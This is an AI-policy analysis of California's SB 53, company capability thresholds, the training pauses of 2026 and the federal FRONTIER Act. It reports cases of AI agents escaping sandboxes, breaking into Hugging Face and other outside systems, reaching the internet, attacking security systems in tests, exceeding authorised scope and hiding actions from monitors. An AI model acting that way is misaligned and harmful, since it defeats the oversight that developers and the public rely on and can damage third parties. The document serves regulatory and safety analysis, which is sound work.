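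On the public evidence, OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it was not required to file a report. If it was required to, and it discovered the incident on 20 July, the deadline was 4 August. By then the company had disclosed the attack publicly, so a report to the state would have added little. A report on the escapes in May or the alarm in June would have been far more useful, but the argument that the law required one is even weaker.

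The first clause has a worse gap. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and nobody was hurt, the clause would not require the developer to report the theft. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has a better definition, which also covers theft of weights that results in damage to or loss of property. Legislators could close much of the gap by using that wording for incident reports too.

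### What the first year has shown

California has yet to publish its own evidence. From 1 January 2027, OES must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both reports will combine cases and leave out names. Incident reports and summaries of internal risk are also exempt from the state's public records law, so outsiders cannot tell what OES has learned in confidence.

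In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and 12 co-authors (2026) describe the purpose of SB 53 as producing evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the claims. Ziosi and her colleagues call the law a critical first step, but say California still has to build up its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information on serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They also treat some basic choices as open, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. One co-author now works at OES and another at Anthropic, so the report draws on people close to the law and to a company it regulates.

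By its own standard, SB 53 has had modest visible results. It did not clearly require any of the most informative accounts of 2026, which were OpenAI's technical report, METR's investigations and Anthropic's review of its test runs. The transparency report it does require probably changed little at the leading companies, because they already published system cards, which the law accepts. For them, the requirement mainly prevents a company from quietly dropping the practice. It may matter more for developers with poor reporting, which was one of the legislature's reasons for acting.

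### Gaps in covering internal use

In January 2026 Kwon and Casper identified three weaknesses in how the new laws treat internal use. The first is scope. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a framework to address a decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. A company whose 30 researchers used a model to run hundreds of experiments a day could dispute whether that use was extensive. California also has no register of the developers it covers, and New York's register lists companies but not the systems they use.

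The second is that reports are due at set intervals, while internal systems change continuously. Neither law specifies which changes to a system require a new disclosure between reports. If Anthropic had sent a quarterly summary on 20 February, the next would have been due on 20 May, after staff had started using Mythos Preview and outside partners had received it.

Even the unit of assessment is unclear. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal agent may call on other AI systems, change code those systems depend on, and start training runs that alter later models. Assessing any one model would miss risks from the combination. The safeguards described in a public system card may also not apply to the "helpful-only" versions, trained to comply with any request, that companies often use internally.

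The third weakness is that the state sees summaries but not the test data behind them, and cannot independently verify them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with drug regulation, in which companies submit detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing. California partly makes up for this gap by protecting whistleblowers, which the RAISE Act does not do. Illinois's audits should help, but an auditor would still need a definition of extensive use.

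SB 53 is also ambiguous, because it does not define "internal use." The July attack came from a capability test. If testing counts as internal use, the risk belonged in OpenAI's next assessment and therefore in its summary to OES. If it doesn't, a company could leave its most dangerous experiments out of its summaries.

### What companies could disclose about internal models

SB 53 requires summaries but barely specifies what they must contain. In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed what to include. Their proposal covers any model that does privileged work, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also use it. Otherwise, a company could exempt a model by releasing it.

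| Category | Examples of what a company would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones; scores on a few tests relevant to AI research; the share of internal computation that runs on them |
| Use | The tasks they do; whether they work unsupervised for seconds, hours or days; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews |
| Safeguards | Monitoring; attempts to make the model fool its monitors; results of tests for misalignment |
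| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; which behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond |

The items on use would help a regulator most, because they show how far a mistake could spread before a person noticed it. If a company reported that its agents worked unsupervised for days and that experts reviewed only a tenth of the agents' changes to the training process, that would indicate a serious risk even if its models had passed every test.

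Disclosure has risks too. Competitors could infer from data on computation that a new model is coming, and they could feel pressure to shift much of their own computing power to internal research if they learned that one company had done so. Details of monitoring could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade it. A company may also fear bad publicity if it admits how little its staff review.

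Charnock and colleagues would handle most of these problems by publishing general summaries and giving sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. After a short delay, companies could disclose how their models are related. They could report test scores with each major update or every 90 days, whichever came first. This seems workable, since companies already publish some of this kind of information. Anthropic, for instance, has reported that its staff felt about four times as productive with Mythos Preview. Companies would still fear embarrassment, because a regulator could find their practices alarming, but disclosure is meant to let regulators discover such practices.

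California already has the confidential channel that this plan needs. But SB 53 does not expressly let OES specify what a summary must contain, so a company could satisfy the law with a much less detailed document. Each state also receives its own reports, though Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that states could exchange them securely on a platform that financial regulators already use.

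### How a compute threshold ages

SB 53 relies on training computation to identify dangerous models, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year:

operations needed after t years = 10^26 / 3^t

| Years after the threshold is set | Operations needed for the same capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 |
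| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

If efficiency improves threefold a year, and a model is barely covered in the law's first year, an equally capable model two years later could use about a ninth of the computation and fall far below the threshold. Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations would still cover the later model, but an equally capable one built about a month after that would fall below it. Faster efficiency gains would make both thresholds outdated sooner.

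Computation used after training makes the measure even less reliable. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model released around the time of the SB 1047 veto. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding because it spent more computation on reasoning before it answered, yet it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. They also ask whether many small agents working together are less dangerous than one large model just because each took less computation to train. The July attack, in which hundreds of agents coordinated, makes that question more pressing.

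Counting the operations is also difficult. SB 53 includes the computation used for reinforcement learning, but it does not make clear whether to include the computation used to generate training data with another model, or to run a failed part of training that the developer then repeats. If agents start to learn continuously while they work, it will be unclear when training ends. Companies near the threshold would have a reason to choose the lower count.

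A fixed threshold can also cover too much. As computing becomes cheaper, ordinary companies will use more than 10^26 operations to train models that are well behind the best. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in a July review of state bills that critics of SB 1047 made both complaints. SB 53's revenue test spares smaller companies most of the burden, but it doesn't extend the law to capable models below the threshold.

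Legislators would have to lower the threshold every year to keep covering a particular dangerous ability, but raise it to keep covering only the most advanced models. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, so that the definition applies to models at the frontier. That suggests raising the threshold and leaving other laws to cover cheaper models that later gain the same dangerous abilities. The department can only advise, so each change would need a new bill.

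### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying the law to companies by size. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this to banking, where a failure in a firm's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight. Drug regulation, by contrast, can focus on each product because a medicine rarely becomes riskier after it leaves the factory.

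Some dangers do not come from any one model. A developer might let a spy steal a training method, hire a saboteur, or abolish an internal safety committee. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination, for example if one is a capable agent and the other can explain how to make a biological weapon.

The approach suits internal use especially well. A covered company might have to report at regular intervals on new abilities or dangerous behaviour in any model it was training, storing or using. Nobody would have to decide when a changed model became a new one, or when testing turned into use. Such a duty would have covered OpenAI's research model during training, whatever its size and whether or not the company meant to sell it.

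A company could try to avoid a spending test by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Lawmakers have long dealt with this tactic, and SB 53 already counts the revenue of affiliates. A spending test would also close a gap in SB 53, which exempts a start-up with little revenue from its main duties even if the start-up spends $2 billion on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept a mixed design as a sensible intermediate step, and SB 53 comes close to one by combining a model test with a revenue test.

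The stronger objection is that companies behind the frontier could also build dangerous models. If the computation needed for a capability falls threefold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $110 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper. A spending threshold would still cover the leading companies, but it would miss a smaller developer that reproduced their earlier work and published the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer. They expect such a world to need heavy investment in defences, and doubt that strict controls on possessing models would work for long without international cooperation.

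Their proposal would also not cover outside testers such as AISI, which do not develop frontier models. A company-based law is better for regulating reporting, security and internal use at the largest developers. Rules on publishing weights and on containing dangerous tests still have to apply to anyone who has a copy of the model, because every copy carries the risk.

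## Company capability thresholds and the training pauses of 2026

SB 53 requires large developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves, so the law's effect depends on what companies put in them. In the leading companies' frameworks, duties begin when tests show that a model can do something dangerous, so nobody has to forecast when that will happen. In 2026 OpenAI rated a model at its framework's highest level for the first time. OpenAI and Anthropic also halted some of their training and testing, mostly in response to accidents.

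### Which thresholds bind development

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three capabilities and sets two thresholds for each.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice make a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one without human help |
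| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for important flaws and ways to exploit them | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or invents and carries out new kinds of attack |
| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model during development; for the first two abilities, also add safeguards against misuse before release | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

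OpenAI's High threshold mainly governs release. OpenAI must tighten security while developing a model that reaches it, but does not need safeguards against misuse until customers get access. For cybersecurity, large-scale internal use also requires safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. The Critical threshold governs development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model.

OpenAI runs automated tests to help decide whether a model has reached a capability level. It sets indicative scores in advance and can ask experts to investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

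Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also used to restrict development. Its 2025 version paired capability thresholds with deployment safeguards and security for model weights, and the security rules applied even to models that Anthropic never released. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), Anthropic had also committed to pausing the training of powerful models if their abilities exceeded the company's own. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) reports that Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals to an acceptable level.

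In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around safety roadmaps and risk reports, and dropped the pledge to pause. Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy still has its threshold for AI-accelerated research, which a model could reach long before release, but reaching a threshold no longer guarantees that training stops.

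### OpenAI's cyber level from High to Critical

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, applying the level to its coding agent GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution. Six months later Astra, which was still in development, did well enough in tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level.

| Date in 2026 | Level | Training and security | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
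| February | High (GPT-5.3-Codex) | The framework's High security standard applies | Customers can use the model, with refusals, automatic filters and action against abusers |
| 7 August | Critical not ruled out (Astra) | Astra work that falls short of stricter controls stops; monitors cover all use of Astra as an agent, including in training | No customers; OpenAI plans tests by government agencies and safety organisations |
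| 1 September | Critical (Astra) | The largest run has resumed under new security rules | Release planned; advanced cyber work only for a small group of testers at first, then for more defenders |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the August measures on the basis of a few days of results, the day after the company reached its conclusion. OpenAI spent the next three and a half weeks gathering better evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had already seen the answers in its training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then watched Astra build an attack that took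 over a computer when the browser opened a file.

The Critical rating did not stop OpenAI from releasing such models. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November the company released a second Critical model, made specifically to find and exploit flaws, to a few vetted customers. OpenAI said it had used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. That is a good reason to give defenders early access. But anyone who stole the weights would gain the same capability, so a rule on who may use the model cannot replace one on how the company stores it.

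### What the companies halted, and for how long

| Halt | Cause | Scope | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra might be Critical | Astra work that did not meet the new controls | Until each kind of work complied |
| OpenAI, to 28 August | Both of the above | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Longer than the two-week pause |
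| Anthropic, summer | Its own models had broken into outside systems | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, reported 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Public release planned for October | Indefinite |

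After the July attack, OpenAI first stopped every run on its research computers in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, a broader halt than the two-week pause suggests. It examined each kind of work before letting it resume, and many Astra runs were still waiting on 18 August. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also deactivated the unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack. Even after the largest run restarted, OpenAI held back some smaller experiments.

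Anthropic described its own suspension in a post of 31 August, a month after disclosing its break-ins.

In September an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates web addresses into network locations, and gained limited access to the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This was faster than in July, when OpenAI took about a week to recognise the attack by its own agents.

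OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company described the restart on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. By then it had cut its training environments off from the live internet and had teams of its own agents try to break out of them. The agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and passed messages between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate. OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. It found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

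Outsiders could confirm only part of this. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had reported on a pilot review from earlier in the year, which found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

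OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra differs from the other halts because it concerned a finished product. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a policy statement of 18 November, that it had held the model back. The problem was how the model behaved, which the Preparedness Framework's thresholds would not have detected because they measure only what a model can do.

### Safety cases for a training run

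In nuclear power and other dangerous industries, a company often has to make a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers should also explain why a system is safe enough to develop.

OpenAI adopted part of that idea in September 2026. In OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because each gain in ability brings new complexity that makes a rigorous argument harder than in aviation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the guidelines:

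- clean the training tasks and penalise cheating, so that training does not reward it;
- attack the sandboxes with snapshots of the model in training, and close any gaps;
- store the record of agents' actions where nobody can alter it;
- keep the model's written reasoning from the automatic graders, so that it doesn't learn to disguise its thoughts;
- monitor agents live, and pause a run automatically before it does harm.

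A safety case for the run that led to the September escape, for example, might have claimed that the model could not reach the internet and that, if it did, monitors would catch it before it did damage. The first claim would have been false, but the monitors worked. OpenAI has since built a control that stops a run's output within 35 seconds of an order, but this does not shorten the 18 minutes that passed before anyone looked at the alert. Claude Mythos 5's malicious software package reached 15 real systems in about an hour, so 18 minutes may be long enough for some harm.

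A safety case can also overstate how well several imperfect safeguards work together. If isolation fails in 1 run out of 100 and monitoring misses 1 escape in 100, an agent would get past both in 1 run out of 10,000, but only if the two failures are independent. An agent that can find an unknown hole in its sandbox is probably also better than average at evading monitors, and the flaw that METR and Redwood found would have helped it do so. The true figure could therefore be much closer to 1 in 100.

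The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but the November statement also describes safeguards for later stages, including internal use, when staff may give a model wider access to the internet, company messages and code. OpenAI acknowledges that the added evidence slows its releases. It has not said that anyone outside the company can reject a safety case, and that power is the main thing a law could add.

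### Whether companies can restrain themselves

No statute required any of these halts. OpenAI stopped its most capable models within a day of the September escape, faster than a regulator could have learned of the incident and issued an order. The halts also cost money. In a post summarised by *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news page, the company argued that a developer that pauses alone can fall behind its competitors, and called for common rules. Still, several pauses took place, which is evidence against the claim that competition makes them impossible.

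Capability thresholds caused few of these halts. Accidents prompted the two-week pause, the September pause and apparently Anthropic's suspension, while only the August restrictions on Astra followed from a threshold. Even then, OpenAI halted nothing after finding that a model met the threshold. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, rated Astra Critical four days later, and in the same announcement judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI may have been right, but the process gave outsiders no chance to object before the decision took effect.

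The framework's wording allows this. It requires a halt only until OpenAI has *specified* safeguards for the Critical level, and OpenAI decides whether they are good enough. In 2025 the company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may already have reached it, OpenAI still described a revision as future work. The company was therefore deciding what safeguards a Critical model needs while it may have been training one, and it had a strong commercial interest in the answer.

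Both companies also make their promises conditional on their rivals' conduct. Anthropic's commitment to pause now depends on its lead over rivals. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and stay more protective than that developer, among other conditions. These clauses are understandable, since a careful company that falls behind may leave the frontier to a careless one, but they also weaken voluntary restraint as competition intensifies.

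An early version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three companies' policies and found that, at the time, they set conditions for halting both development and deployment if safeguards fell short. The policies also allowed the companies to change them later, and Anthropic did so to remove the commitment that would have burdened it most.

Laws such as SB 53, which hold a company to its published framework, solve only part of the problem. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical threshold is in its *Preparedness Framework*, but it has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for complying with California's law and the EU AI Act. The compliance document's processes for assessing and reducing risk apply to models released outside the company, and to internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around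 oversight. If California can enforce only the compliance document, the promise to halt, which is OpenAI's strictest commitment on development, may have no legal force.

The pauses are good evidence that regulating training is technically feasible, since companies can stop a run, repair its environment and restart within weeks. They do little to show that regulation is unnecessary, because the companies paused when they judged that they should and that they could accept the delay, and one of them had already withdrawn its promise to pause in harder conditions.

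### What a statute could borrow

A legislator could copy the division between High and Critical. Developers would then have duties only on security and release for most models, and duties during training for the few most dangerous ones. A statute would still need to separately require developers to stop similar runs after an escape, whatever level the model has reached. OpenAI roughly followed such a rule in September.

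A law could also adopt OpenAI's alarm procedure without dictating how anyone trains a model. When monitors detect that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, they alert the staff on duty. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

Security rules of this kind have support even among people who dislike regulation. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers to rely on existing law for particular industries, but considers security requirements for training the least controversial of the current proposals. He also likes the idea of companies evaluating a model before using it to develop its successor, but doubts that a company's own assessment is enough. Private testers could help, though he warns against copying credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the banks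 whose securities they rated. He prefers something closer to Underwriters Laboratories, an independent product-testing body.

Legislators should not copy the companies' power to change their own rules. Companies need to revise technical details often, but a statute could let a developer tighten its thresholds at once and still require notice or a regulator's consent before it weakens a promise to halt. SB 53 lets a company explain such a change up to 30 days after making it.

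### When the test beneath the trigger is uncertain

For almost four weeks in August, OpenAI did not know whether Astra was Critical. If a statute's duties began only once a test proved that a model was over the threshold, they would not have applied during that time. A developer could also delay those duties by testing slowly. OpenAI instead tightened its controls as soon as it could not rule out the Critical level.

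How much doubt should be enough to justify a halt depends on how bad each mistake would be, as it does when legislators choose a starting date for a law. If leaving a dangerous model without safeguards would be 19 times as bad as a needless halt, a 5% chance that the model is over the threshold justifies halting. A trigger for catastrophic harm should therefore not require proof that the model is over the threshold, though a trigger for minor harm probably should. A regulator who set the bar at 5% would have to accept that up to 19 in 20 halts at that level of doubt would be unnecessary.

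Good results need the same caution. OpenAI tested whether models facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but if OpenAI ran 100 tests, for example, Astra's true rate could still be up to about 3%, which would mean up to about 300 attempts in a run with 10,000 agents. The result is also weak evidence about later versions. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date on 1 September, and within a month it had reportedly shelved Astra's successor for failing to stay within its authorised scope.

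Some thresholds are uncertain because they can be confirmed only after the fact. OpenAI gives two signs that a model has reached the Critical level in self-improvement. The first is an agent that outperforms human research scientists, which would require a judgment. The second is easier to measure. It is progress equal to the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its successor o3 about every four weeks, sustained for several months. If "several months" means three, the company would have made about three such steps before its duty to halt began.

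## The FRONTIER Act and the split between federal and state power

SB 53 requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks, which they can weaken. In 2026 members of Congress proposed federal minimum standards for these frameworks. Their bills would also stop states from making many rules about how developers build models, but states could still regulate how people use them. The line between development and deployment would then determine which government makes a rule, as well as what conduct the rule covers.

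### From a moratorium to the Great American AI Act

Congress had already rejected a much broader form of preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That November President Trump called for a single federal standard, and a month later he signed an executive order seeking a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that displacing state laws would still require votes from both parties.

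Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, attempted that compromise on 4 June 2026 by publishing a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States would have kept their rules on use and deployment. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* reports that general state laws and common-law remedies, such as negligence suits, would also have survived.

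In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish risk frameworks. An explanatory document from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) lists further duties, including third-party audits and incident reports to federal and state regulators. The document describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish this from preempting them.

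Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed for frontier AI, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it displaced so much state law. He did not object to the federal duties themselves, and most of the later argument has been about how much state law should be displaced in exchange for them.

### Whom the FRONTIER Act covers

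On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places greater duties on larger companies.

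| Category | Test, over the previous 36 months | Duties added at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No financial test | Report critical incidents; publish a report on each new model by its release |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a risk framework; hire a yearly compliance auditor; send summaries of internal risk |
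| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The spending tests resemble Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to regulate companies by what they spend on research. But a company must also meet the revenue test. A company that spent $5 billion on research and sold almost nothing would owe only the duties in the first row, even though rules on development matter most when a developer keeps its best models to itself.

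The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official who would run the scheme, could raise these thresholds but not lower them. That suits a law meant to follow the most advanced models, but the Under Secretary could not extend it to cheaper models that later acquire the same dangerous abilities.

### What developers would owe before release

The FRONTIER Act would prohibit a large developer from developing a frontier model unless it files a disclosure statement with the Department of Commerce and pays a fee. This requirement is registration rather than a licence, because the statement covers the company's owners and contacts, not the safety of its plans.

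The risk framework is more demanding. Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements and would review them every year, whereas SB 53 sets no minimum standard. The framework would have to explain how the company protects unreleased weights and how it decides whether to use a model internally. The bill omits the word "extensively", which Kwon and Casper criticised in the state laws because nobody had defined it. It also omits the June draft's item on the risk that a model used internally gets around oversight. A model that evades its developer's control still falls within the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, so Commerce could restore that item through its regulations.

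Every three months, large developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. SB 53 lets a company choose another reasonable schedule for itself, but under the federal bill the Under Secretary would have to agree to it.

The model report requirement applies to release. A developer would have to report when it first made a model available to a third party for use, but not when it gave the model to an outside tester. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026. If the bill had been in force and those partners had accepted confidentiality terms for security reasons, Anthropic could have sent its report to Commerce that day and waited until a wider release to publish it.

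The duty to report incidents would change most for a case like the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 requires a report on stolen weights or loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The federal bill drops that condition, so developers would have to report either one even if nobody was hurt. They would have to report loss of control within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it had happened.

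OpenAI's on-call staff learned on 27 June that agents had taken over an internal server. If that was a loss of control, and the model was above the compute threshold, the bill would have required a report by 30 June, 11 days before the attack on Hugging Face began. But the bill does not define "loss of control", so OpenAI could have argued that it had lost only a server and still controlled the model. The Commerce Department could require extra details in a report, but it would be safer for the statute to define the term to cover any escape from a training or test environment.

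### Licensed verifiers and the standard they would apply

The compliance auditor would check whether a company had followed its framework. For the largest developers, a verifier licensed by Commerce would also judge whether the framework was good enough, including for internal use. The verifier would report to the company and the Under Secretary at least every six months, and within seven days of finding that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held. The July bill would require a verifier for fewer companies than the June draft, which covered every large developer.

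King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, supports this design because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute. Verifiers could change their methods as models changed, and Commerce could revoke the licence of any verifier whose methods became obsolete. This flexibility is an advantage when agents' abilities grow severalfold between the drafting of a law and the day it takes effect.

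The standard is loose. Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. A model with expected benefits of $100 billion and a 5% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage would pass, because the expected damage is $50 billion. The bill also provides no method for weighing lives against revenue. A verifier could demand better safeguards only by arguing that the risk exceeded the benefits, and the developer would know far more about both.

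Even then, the developer would not automatically have to follow the verifier's recommendations. It would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. Commerce could write rules requiring corrective action in some circumstances, and much of the scheme's force would depend on those rules.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that no independent market for this kind of checking exists yet. It wants the government to do the work first and gradually hand it over to approved private firms. The bill instead starts with private firms. The missing market makes this difficult, because a developer's duty to hire a verifier starts only after Commerce has licensed one with room for a client. Developers would also choose and hire their own verifiers, which could create the problem Lorica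 saw in credit-rating agencies. Conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing a licence would help, but people harmed by a catastrophe could not sue a verifier for carelessness, because the bill gives verifiers immunity except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

### A federal power to stop development

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. A provisional order could take effect at once and last up to 45 days, and a final order could last 90 days and be renewed. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years. The order would also cover later models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs, so a developer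 could not escape it by copying the model's abilities into a successor.

The trigger is wider than the word "imminent" suggests. The U.S. House of Representatives text defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending". As in SB 53, a foreseeable and material risk of harm on that scale is enough. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster need not be close. A Secretary might have used that reading in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra was able to attack well-defended systems without help. A developer would answer that this reading leaves "imminent" with no meaning, and a court would probably be reluctant to let the government stop a training run because of a remote possibility.

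The bill would also make this section the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model on the ground that catastrophe is imminent. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary for AI Security but could overrule that official, so a political appointee could ignore a technical warning.

### What states would lose under Section 9(b)

Section 9(b) is narrower than the June draft. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. California's law on training-data summaries, which Trahan's office expected the June draft to displace, would probably survive because it does not concern catastrophic risk. But Section 9(b) drops the June draft's three-year limit, so it would displace state law permanently unless Congress changed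 it.

The FRONTIER Act would block some parts of a state law like Utah's HB 286, which died in the state senate in 2026, and allow others. Utah could not require the public safety plan or the incident reports to a state office that Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes in the bill. It could require the bill's separate plan for protecting children who use chatbots, because Section 9 of the Act exempts rules that protect minors. Whistleblowers' right to sue would probably survive too, because it governs how a company treats its employees rather than what it discloses.

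States may also keep some stronger powers. A law that orders developers to isolate training environments, or to stop a training run after an escape, does not require disclosure, audits or incident reporting. Under the wording of the July bill, a state might therefore be able to order a company to stop training but not to report why it had to stop. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this, and a developer would argue in court that any such order depended on information the state could no longer demand.

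The Act's most serious gap is that Section 9 protects any company that builds an AI model, while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. A developer whose model used 5 × 10^25 operations would owe no federal incident report, and no state could impose a new duty to make one. As training becomes more efficient, more dangerous models would fall into this gap.

The bill also sets no later starting date for preemption under Section 9, so it would apply from the day the president signed the bill, a year before federal frameworks were due. California might be unable to enforce SB 53 in the meantime, although much depends on the word "new", which the bill leaves undefined. SB 53 would survive entirely if "new" means duties that states create after the federal law, but would be mostly displaced if it means duties that go beyond other existing law. Congress could remove this gap by adding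 one sentence that delays preemption until the matching federal duty begins.

### One national rule or many

In *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, published by Bloomberg Government, Obernolte and Trahan accept that states have done serious work but argue that the risks cross state lines. Dean W. Ball argues in a draft statute that differing state rules on the design, training and release of models burden interstate commerce, especially for start-ups and open-source developers. Ball would likewise leave uses and deployments to the states.

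The best reason for this division is that a developer can adapt a product to each state but cannot easily train a different model for each. A bank can set its agent to ask for confirmation of a payment in Colorado but not in Texas. If Illinois regulates training, however, its rule also governs the model used in every other state. The strictest state would in effect set national policy, even though most of the people affected could not vote there.

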